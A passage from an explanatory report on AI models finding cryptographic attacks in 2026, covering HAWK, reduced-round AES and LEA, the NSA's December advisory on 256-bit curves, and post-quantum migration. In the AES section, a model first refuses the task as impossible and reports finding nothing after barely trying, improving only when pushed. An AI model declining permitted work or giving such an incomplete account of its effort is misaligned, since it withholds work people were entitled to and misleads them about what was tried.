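Anthropic gives HAWK-256's strength as 2^64 before the attack and 2^38 after it. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) points out that the first figure does not appear in the paper's cost table, which lists 2^62 and 2^38 under the rough Core-SVP measure. The Hacker News (2026) reports an expected running time of three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, which would cost about $7 at Section 4's price of two cents per core-hour.

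Finding and checking the attack took Mythos Preview about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. Several copies of the model worked in parallel, with access to mathematical software and published papers. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible before another found a way to use it. The human in charge had expertise in theoretical computer science but not in lattices, and mostly advised on project management. The result was easy to check because HAWK's reference software accepted signatures made with the recovered keys.

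The designers confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK the next day. Doubling its parameters would have restored its strength but made it uncompetitive.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had produced a separate attack, also with little human guidance. Hengyi Luo revealed this on NIST's mailing list after an anonymous preprint dated 17 July. The attack uses a different mathematical approach and is weaker than Anthropic's, because it leads to shortest-vector problems in dimension 3n/4 + 1, or 385 for HAWK-512. Still, two companies' models found separate weaknesses within weeks, which makes it less likely that Anthropic was just lucky.

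AI also helped to refute an attack on HAWK. In June, human researchers proposed an attack that would run in polynomial time if four unproved assumptions held. Saarinen spent two days implementing much of it with models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A crucial step worked in 17 of 2,467 trials at n = 8 and in none of 51 at n = 16. One of the four assumptions was wrong, and the quantity that determines how many attempts the attack needs grew about 360-fold when n doubled, while the claimed bound allowed roughly eightfold growth.

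### The attack on seven rounds of AES

AES-128 scrambles each block of data in ten rounds. Cryptanalysts attack versions with fewer rounds to see how much security margin the full cipher has. The best earlier attack on seven rounds, from 2013, was a meet-in-the-middle attack like the one on double DES. The attacker prepares a table of patterns that can occur in the middle of the cipher, guesses nine bytes of key material, uses the guess to compute a pattern from real ciphertexts, and looks for that pattern in the table.

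Mythos Preview found a way to avoid guessing one of the nine bytes. Its new fingerprint for the patterns, which it named the Möbius Bridge, is the same for all 256 values of that byte. The fingerprint exploits the algebra of the AES step that replaces one byte with another. It takes longer to compute than the old table entries, but further optimizations recovered most of the lost time. The running time fell from 2^99 to between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4, a speedup of 200 to 800 times.

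That speedup overstates the progress, because the attacker still needs 2^105 chosen blocks encrypted under one key. A machine that encrypted blocks as fast as the Bitcoin network computed hashes in late 2025 would take about 1,300 years to produce them. A variant that balances data against time has an overall complexity of 2^96.3, which is 2.7 bits lower than the 2013 attack's 2^99. The attack doesn't affect the full ten rounds.

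The model at first declined to try, saying that nobody could improve on existing attacks. A researcher built software that let it propose and test ideas, then sent a few short messages telling it to look for something new. It found the Möbius Bridge three days after starting on seven-round AES and refined the attack over the next few days, at a cost of about $100,000. Two researchers who were not cryptography experts then took almost a month to become confident that it was correct. Nobody can run the attack on seven-round AES, so they tested its parts separately and ran a complete version on a small AES-like cipher with a 24-bit key.

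The estimated difficulty of attacking a reduced-round version of LEA, a less famous cipher that ISO standardized for small devices, fell much further. The best published attack on 13 of LEA's 24 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of messages and 2^86 work. Anthropic reports a preliminary attack on those 13 rounds that needs fewer than 2^30 messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. LEA has received much less scrutiny than AES, so earlier estimates of its security rested on weaker evidence.

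Aumasson thinks the most significant result may be that Mythos Preview found no stronger attack on AES. He quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who calls symmetric ciphers "very messy" and robust, and doubts that many more hours of raw intelligence will help much against them. Aumasson predicts that language models won't break any established cryptographic scheme. His arguments support this prediction for ciphers and hash functions, but they depend on those designs lacking structure, and public-key schemes need structure.

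### What a failed search is worth

A failed search for flaws is stronger evidence that a scheme is secure when the search was more likely to find a flaw if one existed. Suppose a cryptographer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a scheme has a serious flaw. If a search that would find such a flaw half the time finds nothing, the chance falls to about 5 percent. If the search would find it only one time in twenty, the chance falls to about 9.5 percent.

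The attack on HAWK suggests that expert review misses more flaws than many people assumed. According to Saarinen, HAWK's designers already knew most of the ideas behind the attack. Reviewers did not combine them in two rounds of review, but a model did in 60 hours. Confidence in other young, structured schemes should therefore fall somewhat, even for those with no known flaws. If a model that can find flaws like HAWK's seriously tries to break a scheme and fails, that is new evidence that the scheme is strong.

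An AI model's failure to break a scheme is some evidence that the scheme is secure, but it is hard to say how much, because nobody knows how often these models miss a flaw. Benchmarks give a rough idea. CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 tasks released in July 2026, includes many weak or weakened schemes, and five models broke between 65 and 86 percent of those in its easier tier. They might do worse on unpublished flaws, since they may have seen the known attacks in training. Repeated failures by one model are weaker evidence than failures by different models, which are less likely to overlook the same things.

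The AES work shows why the details of a failed search matter. In the first runs, the model barely tried, then reported that it had found nothing because "there's nothing easy to find". It improved the seven-round attack once the researcher insisted. Without those details, the first reports could have been mistaken for evidence that the attack was already the best possible.

In November, CIRG, the review group that assessed the lattice attack, asked AI laboratories to report what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. Human cryptanalysts rarely report this. Aumasson notes that people have spent thousands of hours on symmetric ciphers, and that most of this work went unpublished because it was unsuccessful. Naskrecki did report three targets on which the AI agents found no attack, alongside the eight that failed.

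Successful attacks need documentation too, because models can produce convincing errors faster than people can check them. Saarinen has argued that AI-assisted attacks should always come with a machine-checkable proof or a working demonstration on a smaller target. Secrecy can prevent the reporting of both successful and failed attacks. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), the two companies said on 5 December that they would not publish their methods for attacking some cryptography in current use, and they named no algorithm. Withholding a working attack can protect users for a while, but that is a much weaker reason to withhold a list of systems that resisted, because the list would give attackers little help.

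### How large should the margin be?

NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards but that AI made it urgent to re-evaluate projections. Past losses of security give some idea of how much margin a designer should allow for undiscovered attacks.

| Scheme | Earlier estimate | Later estimate | Share of bits lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128, all ten rounds | 2^128 | 2^126 | 1.5% |
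| Kyber-512, 2020 to 2022 (disputed) | 2^151 | 2^137 | 9% |
| HAWK-512, proven bound | 2^150 | 2^108 | 28% |
| HAWK-512, less cautious estimate | 2^150 | 2^81 | 46% |
| HAWK-1024, proven bound | 2^288 | 2^182 | 37% |
| HAWK-1024, less cautious estimate | 2^288 | 2^147 | 49% |

A security margin of a few bits would have been enough for a well-studied cipher. Aumasson has argued that many symmetric designs already use more rounds than they need. Margins for public-key systems can also be too large. Lenstra and Verheul allowed for far more improvement in factoring algorithms than has occurred.

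For a young scheme with a lot of structure, 20 extra bits of security would have made little difference. HAWK lost up to half its bits at once, so keeping 128 after such a loss would have required starting with 256. CIRG recommends using the highest security level of the current standards that each application can support. For ML-KEM, that means a public key of 1,568 bytes instead of 800. The Kyber team estimated in 2020 that breaking the larger size would take about 2^287 gates, so even an attack that halved the exponent would take about as much computation as finding an AES-128 key.

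No key size would have made SIKE secure. Castryck and Decru broke its largest version, meant to be as strong as AES-256, in under 21 hours, only about 20 times as long as the smallest version took. A second scheme that doesn't share the flaw can protect against this kind of failure. CIRG therefore also encourages hybrids, which combine two schemes and stay secure if either one does, provided the two rest on different mathematics.

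## How strong are 256-bit elliptic curves?

Most secure web connections and cryptocurrency wallets rely on an elliptic curve with about 2^256 points. The common ones are the US government standard P-256, Bernstein's Curve25519, and secp256k1, which Bitcoin uses. Standards rate them at 128 bits of security because the best published attack, Pollard's rho method, takes about 2^128 steps. In December 2026, US and British officials revealed a discovery that affects some cryptography in current use. They did not name the algorithms, but many cryptographers suspect these curves are affected.

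### Where the 128 bits come from

John Pollard's rho method, published in 1978, finds the secret number k behind a victim's public key Q = kP, where P is the starting point. The attacker computes many points of the form aP + bQ, recording a and b for each, until two different combinations give the same point. The resulting equation reveals k.

On the small curve from Section 1, with P = (5, 1), n is 19. Suppose the public key Q is (0, 6), and the attacker finds that 5P + 5Q and 7P + 2Q are both (6, 3). Then 3Q = 2P, so 3k must leave remainder 2 when divided by 19. The only solution is k = 7.

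The attacker doesn't have to store every point, and many processors can share the search (Section 3). Each point determines the next one. For example, the last digits of its x-coordinate can decide which of a few fixed combinations to add. The points form a path that ends in a loop, shaped like the Greek letter ρ.

As in other collision searches, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of points, so a match takes about 1.25√n steps on average. A point and its negative have the same x-coordinate, and treating them as one reduces the average to about 0.89√n, or 2^127.8 steps for P-256. Curve25519 takes 2^125.8 steps because it uses only about 2^252 of its points. An extra symmetry in secp256k1 reduces the average for that curve to 2^127.0 steps.

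Public attacks have only solved much smaller problems. In 2009 a team in Switzerland took about six months to solve a 112-bit problem on more than 200 PlayStation 3 consoles. The largest solved problem in the standard lists of records dates from 2016, when Bernstein, Lange and colleagues used programmable chips to solve one in a group of about 2^117 points. P-256 would take roughly 2^69 times as many steps.

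### Shoup's lower bound

In 1997 Victor Shoup proved that no attack that ignores the structure of the curve can do much better than Pollard's. In his model, the attacker sees a random label in place of each point. The attacker can give a referee two labels and receive the label of the sum or difference of the two points, but can learn nothing else from the labels. The proof, for a prime n, has three steps.

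1. The referee puts off choosing the secret k. Each point the attacker requests is some combination aP + bQ, which the referee records as the formula a + bX, where X stands for the secret. Two points get the same label only if their formulas are identical.
2. After m requests there are about m²/2 pairs of formulas. Two different formulas agree for at most one value of X modulo n, just as two different straight lines cross at most once.
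3. The referee now draws k at random. The chance that some pair of formulas agrees at this k is at most about m²/2n. If none does, every label was correct, and the labels favour no remaining value of k over another, so the attacker can only guess.

With m = 2^85 requests and a group of order n = 2^256, the chance of success is about 2^-87. A good chance of success requires about 2^128 requests, about as many as Pollard's method needs.

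The theorem doesn't cover attacks that use the coordinates of real points. It also applies to the original Diffie–Hellman key exchange if the attacker can only multiply and divide labels. But the numbers those labels represent often factor into small primes, and the best attacks use this to run much faster than the square-root bound. Nobody has published an equally effective method for standard curves over prime fields.

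Some special families of curves are weak. In the late 1990s several researchers found a polynomial-time attack on curves with exactly as many points as their field has elements, and Weil descent breaks some other curves (Section 6). Standards exclude the known weak families. The subexponential algorithms from the autumn of 2026 also use more than the labels, but at 256 bits they appear slower than Pollard's method. The theorem does not cover Shor's algorithm because that algorithm needs a quantum computer.

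To break P-256 in far fewer than 2^128 steps, an attack run on an ordinary computer must therefore use some property of the curve or its field. Whether the attack would also work on Curve25519 and secp256k1 depends on which property it uses.

### The official statements

On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) published an advisory, "Immediate Actions to Push Toward Post-Quantum", urging owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. In the accompanying press release, quoted by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, the agency wrote that AI companies had reported new findings that affect the security of some current cryptography.

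The same day, the NSA issued a joint statement with the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. They confirmed the disclosures but, after consulting the companies, judged that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography." They did not identify the affected algorithms or estimate the resources an attack would require.

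Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle then backed the government's guidance in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). In the short statement, they urged only a faster migration and did not mention a discovery.

At first it was unclear whether the agencies meant the theoretical lattice attack that Anthropic had published two days earlier. On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that they did not. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes him as saying, "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid." He said it concerned other algorithms in current use, but would not name them or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. The NCSC had learned of it from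 its US partner through classified channels. Whitehouse said there was no immediate threat, and he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery.

### Does the advisory point to P-256?

The NSA told operators to list the algorithms each system uses and to look especially for ones missing from the NSA's approved suites. These included elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, the signature scheme EdDSA, old Diffie–Hellman groups, and pairing-based cryptography, which relies on special curves. P-384 and P-521 are larger curves from the same family as P-256. For systems that cannot move to post-quantum signatures yet, the NSA allowed P-384 or 3,072-bit RSA for the root keys used to certify all the others, and 2,048-bit RSA where old equipment requires it.

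The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda concluded from these examples that 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, points out that the list excludes P-256 directly and Curve25519 by excluding EdDSA, and that most pairing-based systems also use groups of about 2^256 points. He also infers that the attack runs on ordinary computers. A new quantum algorithm would be a significant threat only if someone had also made great progress in building quantum computers, and the NSA mentioned no such progress.

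Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less convinced. The NSA's earlier guidance already chose P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so Hurst would expect the new advisory to name them whether or not anyone had found a new attack. He suspects the advisory is urgent simply because AI is getting better at mathematics and government systems take years to change. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi made a similar point, according to int08h. The NSA dropped P-256 about a decade ago, so leaving it out again is weak evidence of a new break. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, note that the NSA had approved none of the listed algorithms for national security systems and did not call any of them broken or weakened.

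However, the earlier guidance doesn't fully explain the list. In *What do we do with keys?*, Garrett (2026) observes that that guidance also ruled out RSA keys shorter than 3,072 bits, yet the NSA did not include them among its examples. Standards rate 2,048-bit RSA at 112 bits of security and P-256 at 128, so it is odd to tolerate 2,048-bit RSA in old equipment but not P-256. One innocent explanation is that some old devices can use only 2,048-bit RSA, while the NSA may know of none that supports P-256 but not P-384. The NSA also presented its list as examples, so an omission may mean little.

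Google's response is harder to explain with old NSA policy. Its Chrome browser will stop trusting P-256 keys that belong to certificate authorities, the organizations that vouch for websites' identities, but will keep trusting their 2,048-bit RSA keys. The NSA's suites exclude both types of key, and Google doesn't have to follow them. Matthew Garrett takes Chrome's choice as a sign that P-256 is now weaker than 2,048-bit RSA.

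Chrome will also still accept P-256 keys for individual websites, although it rejects 1,024-bit RSA, which is conventionally rated at 80 bits. Garrett tentatively suggests that this might set a lower limit on the strength of P-256. That inference is weaker, because Google may accept more risk for individual websites' keys. An attacker with one of those keys can impersonate only that site, whereas an attacker with an authority's key can impersonate any site.

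The security writer Bruce Schneier reported hearing from "a reliable source" that P-256 was broken, in the cryptographer's sense that an attack takes less work than it should, but he did not know the details. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said the company had received a briefing and told engineers to assume that the warning covered RSA as well as elliptic curves. Prince may have meant only that both need replacing because a quantum computer would break them.

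P-256 probably has fewer than 128 bits of security. The advisory alone would not justify that conclusion, but Whitehouse confirmed a new attack on something in use, and Chrome singled out P-256. This evidence does not show how many bits of security P-256 has lost.

### The puzzle of 2015

The NSA first dropped P-256 from its recommendations in 2015. Its new suite required P-384, which has 192 bits of security, for elliptic curves, but accepted 3,072-bit RSA, which has only 128. The agency also advised vendors that had not yet adopted elliptic curves to save their money for post-quantum algorithms.

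Koblitz and Menezes examined this policy at the time in *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* and wrote that P-256 had "mysteriously vanished". The NSA's stated reasons were progress in quantum computing and old RSA equipment that would stay in use longer than planned. Neither reason explains why the NSA dropped P-256 but brought back RSA at the same security level, because a quantum computer would break both.

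In *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, Wang (2026) proposes that the NSA already had an expensive but feasible attack on 256-bit curves, and that AI models have now found the same attack, so keeping it secret no longer works. Wang asks how else the NSA could be so sure, weeks after a surprise discovery, that nobody would soon extend it to P-384.

There are more ordinary explanations. The 2015 suite covered information up to top secret, for which the NSA had already required P-384. It also dropped AES-128, which nobody takes as a sign that AES-128 is broken. If the new attack has a known running time, cryptographers can calculate its effect on larger curves without a decade of study. Whitehouse called the discovery new, which counts slightly against Wang's theory, although an official might not reveal that an ally had known about it for years.

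### The unconfirmed report of N/3 bits

By 5 December a more specific rumour was circulating that a new algorithm reduces the security of an N-bit curve from N/2 bits to N/3, and that nothing has changed for RSA (Cook, 2026, *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*). No official had confirmed this, and nobody had published such an algorithm. If the rumour is true, it has the following consequences at Section 4's price of $1 per 2^60 operations.

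| Curve | Bits at N/2 | Bits at N/3 | Cost of one key at N/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-224 | 112 | 75 | $26,000 |
| P-256 | 128 | 85 | $42 million |
| P-384 | 192 | 128 | $300 quintillion |

P-384 would then have the strength that people expected of P-256, which fits the NSA's advice. An estimate of 85 bits also falls between the strengths of the two RSA sizes that Garrett compared with P-256. But many other attacks would fit the same evidence, so it only weakly supports the rumour.

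John D. Cook estimates that the energy for an 85-bit attack would cost between $10 million and $1 billion. Section 4's figures for Bitcoin mining chips give a cost within that range. The attack takes 2^(256/3) ≈ 2^85.3 operations, or about 4.9 × 10^25. At 20 joules per trillion operations, it uses 9.7 × 10^14 joules, or 270 million kilowatt-hours, which costs $37 million at $0.1359 per kilowatt-hour. Adding a share of the hardware cost gives roughly the $42 million in the table.

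This calculation treats each operation as one double SHA-256 hash. Adding two points on a 256-bit curve takes several multiplications of large numbers, which need perhaps ten times as many logic gates as a double hash. If each operation in the new attack were a point addition, the price would be about $420 million, still within Cook's range. An attacker who wanted one key within a year would have to buy all the machines at the start. By the same reckoning, they would spend between $60 million and $600 million on hardware and electricity, plus the cost of designing the chip.

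Cook's range implies that a dollar buys between 2^55 and 2^62 operations, which is reasonable only for custom chips. The gaming GPUs used against SHA-1 computed about 2^48 hashes per dollar, and at that rate the attack would cost $170 billion. The range also leaves little room for a hidden constant. If the attack took 30 times 2^85.3 operations, even the lower price of $42 million would rise to nearly $1.3 billion.

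Memory could change the answer far more. Pollard's method needs very little memory, but an attack that had to store 2^85 points of 32 bytes each would need about a billion exbibytes. int08h also considers what the attacker needs besides the public key. An attack that needs many signatures from one device threatens far fewer keys. If the attack starts with a table computed once, breaking later keys could take much less computation than breaking the first.

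The second stage of a known two-stage attack already has the exponent N/3. For P-256, this stage would find each key in about 2^85 steps, but only after the infeasible precomputation described in Section 2. Shoup's theorem rules out a generic attack that takes only 2^85 steps in total, so if the rumour is about a complete attack, that attack must exploit the structure of the curves.

At tens of millions of dollars per key, an attacker would have to choose targets carefully. Breaking the temporary key for one web connection exposes only that connection, while breaking a certificate authority's key could let an attacker impersonate any website. Justin Drake, a cryptocurrency security researcher, told people holding less than $10 million that they did not need to act, which Cook takes as a hint that Drake reached a similar cost estimate. Garrett gives the example of a P-256 key inside a security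 chip. Physically extracting the key costs at most tens of thousands of dollars, so at $42 million, breaking the curve would still cost far more than attacking the chip.

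## How is the move to post-quantum cryptography going?

Post-quantum algorithms should protect against both a quantum computer and the undisclosed discovery behind the NSA's December advisory. Most web traffic through one of the largest network companies already uses them for key exchange, which keeps a connection private. The move has barely started for digital signatures, which prove who is at the other end.

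### Why the move has to come before the machine

An attacker can copy encrypted traffic today and decrypt it years later. At the start of a typical web connection, two computers send each other points on an elliptic curve and use them to derive an AES key. An attacker who intercepts the connection can store the points along with the encrypted data. A future quantum computer could find the secret number behind one of the points, which is enough to derive the AES key and decrypt the data. Upgrading the two computers after the traffic is copied doesn't protect the copied data. The NSA wrote in December that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data for this purpose, as quoted by Tsai.

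The mathematician Michele Mosca expressed this problem as an inequality. Suppose the data must stay secret for x years, the migration will take y years, and someone will have a code-breaking machine in z years. If x + y > z, some data will become readable too early. Traffic sent t years from now must stay secret until year t + x, so the exposed traffic is what people send between year z − x and the end of the migration in year y.

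| Secrecy needed (x) | Migration (y) | Machine (z) | Exposed traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4 years | 10 years | none |
| 5 years | 10 years | 10 years | everything sent in the last five years of the migration |
| 10 years | 4 years | 10 years | everything sent during the migration |
| 25 years | 4 years | 10 years | the same, plus everything sent in the past 15 years |

Realistic values of x and y are worrying. Wiley Rein's *Migrating From Traditional Algorithms To Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) cites NIST as observing that past cryptographic transitions took 10 to 20 years. Membrey's *AI and encryption* (2026) gives mergers, medical histories and journalists' sources as examples of data that must stay secret for ten years. It also cites a survey of experts who, on average, put the chance of a code-breaking quantum computer within ten years at between 28 and 49 percent. An organization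 whose x and y add up to ten years is taking that risk. Membrey works for ExpressVPN, which sells post-quantum connections, but he did not conduct the survey.

The first machines won't be able to decrypt everything that attackers have stored. At Google's estimate of 18 to 23 minutes per key, a quantum computer running continuously would recover fewer than 30,000 elliptic-curve keys a year, and each web connection normally uses a new key. An attacker with millions of recorded connections would have to choose among them, and might prefer to attack a signing key instead.

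### The replacements

NIST published three post-quantum standards in 2024 and is preparing more.

ML-KEM replaces elliptic-curve key exchange. One computer publishes a set of noisy equations whose solution only it knows. The other uses them to encrypt a random 256-bit value and sends back the ciphertext. The first computer decrypts it, and both derive a key from the value. The security of ML-KEM depends on the difficulty of the structured version of learning with errors.

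ML-DSA is a signature scheme from the same family. The signer combines a secret list of small numbers with fresh random ones, discards any result that would reveal something about the secret, and publishes one that doesn't. Forging a signature requires solving a structured-lattice problem.

SLH-DSA signs messages using only a hash function. In the simplest such scheme, the signer creates two random strings for each of the 256 bits of a message's hash and publishes the hashes of all 512 strings. To sign, the signer reveals one string from each pair, depending on whether the corresponding bit is 0 or 1. Each set of strings can sign only once, because a second signature would reveal more strings, which an attacker could combine to forge a signature. SLH-DSA uses more compact versions of this scheme and links a huge number of these one-time keys to one short public key through trees of hashes.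 The smallest version needs about two million hash computations per signature. However, SLH-DSA requires very little trust in new mathematics, because other signature schemes also hash the message first and fail if the hash function does.

HQC, which NIST chose in March 2025 as a backup for ML-KEM, is based on error-correcting codes. To break it, an attacker has to solve equations modulo 2 in which a small share of the right-hand sides is wrong. Cryptanalysts have studied this problem since the 1960s. However, HQC's equations follow a repeating pattern to save space, so its security also depends on that pattern not helping attackers.

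The table gives sizes in bytes. Regenscheid (2026), of NIST, presented the ML-DSA figures.

| Scheme | Use | Public key | Ciphertext or signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| X25519 (Curve25519) | key exchange | 32 | 32 (second public key) |
| ML-KEM-768 | key exchange | 1,184 | 1,088 |
| HQC, smallest version | key exchange | about 2,200 | about 4,400 |
| ECDSA with P-256 | signatures | 64 | 64 |
| ML-DSA-44 | signatures | 1,312 | 2,420 |
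| SLH-DSA, smallest version | signatures | 32 | 7,856 |

The fastest SLH-DSA version at the highest security level has signatures of nearly 50 kilobytes. In April 2026 NIST drafted extra versions for keys that sign only a limited number of messages, according to the publication list on its *Post-Quantum Cryptography* page.

### Two locks on one connection

Most post-quantum web connections use a hybrid of ML-KEM-768 and X25519, the key exchange on Curve25519. *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026) describes how a hybrid works in TLS 1.3, the current protocol for secure web connections.

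1. The browser sends an X25519 public key and an ML-KEM public key, 1,216 bytes in total.
2. The server replies with its own X25519 public key and an ML-KEM ciphertext, 1,120 bytes in total.
3. Both sides compute one shared secret from the curve and another from ML-KEM.
4. They join the two secrets together and feed the result into a function that derives the keys for the session.

An attacker who has only one of the secrets still can't compute the session keys. In 2019, Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE on real web traffic in a hybrid with X25519. When Castryck and Decru broke SIKE three years later, anyone who had recorded that traffic still had to break X25519 to read it.

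Some government agencies don't like hybrids, which mean more code to test and a second migration later to remove the older half. The NSA says in its guidance for national security systems that it trusts ML-KEM and ML-DSA on their own and does not require hybrids for security, though it accepts some for compatibility. Vought, who directs the White House budget office (OMB), lets civilian agencies use hybrids but calls them an "intricate and resource-intensive stopgap". The French and German cybersecurity agencies, by contrast, recommend them. In 2025 Bernstein objected to a proposed internet standard for using ML-KEM alone in TLS and blamed the NSA's influence. Supporters answered that nobody would have to use it.

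Ivezic (2026) reports in *NIST IR 8547 Final* that NIST's October transition report confirms a way for products with hybrid key exchange to pass federal validation.

For key exchange, the case for hybrids is strong. Combining X25519 with ML-KEM adds only 32 bytes in each direction and little computing time, and browser makers have already done the engineering. The hybrid also protects users from mistakes in ML-KEM software, which is newer and less tested. If the December discovery does weaken 256-bit curves, X25519 will provide less protection, but an attacker must still break ML-KEM.

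Hybrid signatures are harder to justify. The signer makes two signatures on the same data, and the recipient must check both. But if someone breaks ML-DSA, recipients can usually stop accepting it, and a forger can't read old messages. The extra signature is more useful in devices that can't receive updates.

### Why signatures take longer

When a browser opens a secure connection, the website sends its public key in a certificate signed by a certificate authority. The authority's own key may need another certificate, and public logs add signatures to show that they have recorded the website's certificate. A typical connection carries five signatures and two public keys. Together these take up 448 bytes with P-256 and 14,724 bytes with ML-DSA-44, which is about a dozen network packets before the page starts to load.

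Replacing certificates also requires more people to act than replacing key exchange. A browser maker and a server operator can introduce a new key exchange themselves, and every connection that uses it is immediately safer from an attacker who records traffic to decrypt later. New certificates need authorities to issue them, hardware to store the signing keys, logs to record them and browser makers to approve the authorities. Even then, a site's new certificate gives little protection while browsers still accept the old kind, because an attacker who can forge elliptic-curve signatures can present a forged old certificate instead. The benefit comes when browsers stop accepting the old algorithms, which would cut off any site that hasn't upgraded.

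Replacing signatures was also less urgent for years. Forging a signature requires a code-breaking machine at the time of the forgery, so recording traffic today doesn't help. For most signatures, x in Mosca's inequality is therefore zero, and the migration only has to finish before such a machine exists. But if a car or an industrial controller will rely on the same built-in key for 20 years, its working life takes the place of x, so manufacturers should change the key before they sell the device.

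Engineers have found a way to shrink the certificates. GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026) describes Merkle Tree Certificates, which the internet standards body IETF is still developing. The authority checks that an applicant controls a domain and adds a record of its public key to a log. It hashes the records in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on until one hash represents the whole log. The authority and another trusted party sign that hash, and browsers download it in advance. The website only has to send the few hashes that connect its record to the signed hash.

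For a log with a million records, linking a record to the signed hash takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes. The site must also send its ML-DSA-44 public key and one signature to prove it holds the matching secret key, which brings the total to about 4,400 bytes instead of 14,724. A browser that hasn't downloaded the latest signed hash needs a longer certificate that includes the large signatures.

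### The deadlines

On 22 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14412, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026). It covers civilian agencies' "high value assets" and the systems where a breach would do the most damage. Ars Technica's *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto* (2026) reports that the new deadline is about five years earlier than before for many organizations. The order also gives regulators until 19 December to propose a rule requiring federal contractors to meet the post-quantum standards by the end of 2030.

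Two days later Vought put the order into effect with memorandum M-26-15. Agencies had 120 days to submit a plan. They are to spend 2026 and 2027 mostly on finding out where they use cryptography, run pilots until 2028, and then move their priority systems. Systems with data that will still be sensitive in 2030 are on the priority list.

*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) gives NIST's dates for retiring the old algorithms. NIST will deprecate them after 2030, meaning that users may continue at their own risk, and disallow them after 2035. The draft deprecated only keys rated at 112 bits of security, such as 2,048-bit RSA. According to Ivezic, the final report extends deprecation to RSA and elliptic curves at all approved sizes.

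The earliest date is January 2027, when the NSA's timetable for national security systems starts with new purchases (EconoTimes, *NSA Warns Future Quantum Computers Could Break Widely Used Public-Key Cryptography*, 2026). The EU and Britain published their plans in 2025.

| Set by | Covers | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | national security systems | new purchases must support post-quantum algorithms from 1 January 2027; equipment that can't support them goes by the end of 2030; the algorithms become mandatory by the end of 2031 |
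| White House | priority civilian federal systems | key exchange by the end of 2030, signatures by the end of 2031 |
| OMB | remaining civilian federal systems | 2035 |
| NIST | users of its standards | RSA and elliptic curves deprecated after 2030 and disallowed after 2035 |
| EU | member states | first steps by the end of 2026, high-risk uses by the end of 2030, as many others as feasible by the end of 2035 |
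| Britain's NCSC | mainly large organizations and critical infrastructure | inventory and plan by 2028, highest priorities by 2031, everything by 2035 |

Mosca's inequality implies that even the 2030 deadline is late for long-lived secrets. An agency that changes its key exchange on the last permitted day will still be sending vulnerable traffic in December 2030. If that traffic must stay secret for ten years, the agency is relying on nobody having a quantum computer that can decrypt it before December 2040. Waiting until 2035 extends that reliance to 2045. An agency with such data should move its key exchange first, and wait until the official deadline only if it can't move sooner.

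### How far the migration has come

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, publishes the most useful adoption figures. Over half of the human traffic it received in October 2025 used post-quantum key exchange (Cloudflare, *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025*, 2025). The share passed 65 percent by April 2026 (Cloudflare, 2026), and GeekRadar gives 73 percent for December 2026. Growth therefore slowed from roughly 15 percentage points in five months to about 8 in the next eight months. Most of the early gains probably came from browsers that update themselves, which leaves older devices and software that few people maintain still to switch.

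The 73 percent covers only the connection between a visitor and Cloudflare. Cloudflare often makes a second connection to the website's own server, which may use older cryptography. The figure also excludes traffic from automated programs and the use of signatures. All of those protected connections still use an older certificate to identify the website.

On 3 December Cloudflare (2026) moved its deadline for becoming fully post-quantum from 2029 to 2027, citing research accelerated by AI. The company has tested Merkle Tree Certificates with Google's Chrome browser and aims to be ready to issue them for free by the end of March 2027. Browsers won't trust them automatically. Zorz (2026), in *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027*, reports that Cloudflare has applied to four root programs, through which browser and software makers decide which authorities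 to trust. Cloudflare's 2027 deadline applies to its own products and infrastructure, so websites and browsers could take longer.

Hardware will move to post-quantum cryptography more slowly than the web, because many devices check software updates against a public key permanently built into a chip. If that key can't be changed, the owner has to replace the chip or the whole device. Vought's memorandum tells agencies to identify systems that can't support post-quantum or hybrid cryptography and prioritize them for replacement. In Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline*, Sharon Goldberg of Cloudflare suggests sending traffic from old equipment that must stay in service through a post-quantum tunnel. This protects the data while it crosses the network, but the device will still accept a forged software update.

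Payment cards have little room for larger signatures. When a shop's terminal is offline, it can check that a chip card is genuine by verifying an RSA signature from the card. The card industry's specifications limit these keys to 1,984 bits so that a 248-byte signature fits into one message from card to terminal. An ML-DSA-44 signature would need ten messages, sent by a chip with little memory while a customer waits. Online payment approval depends mainly on symmetric keys shared by the card and the bank, and quantum computers threaten these keys far less. Banks and shops therefore mainly need to fix the offline check, but they can only do so by replacing both cards and terminals.

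### Building systems that can change again

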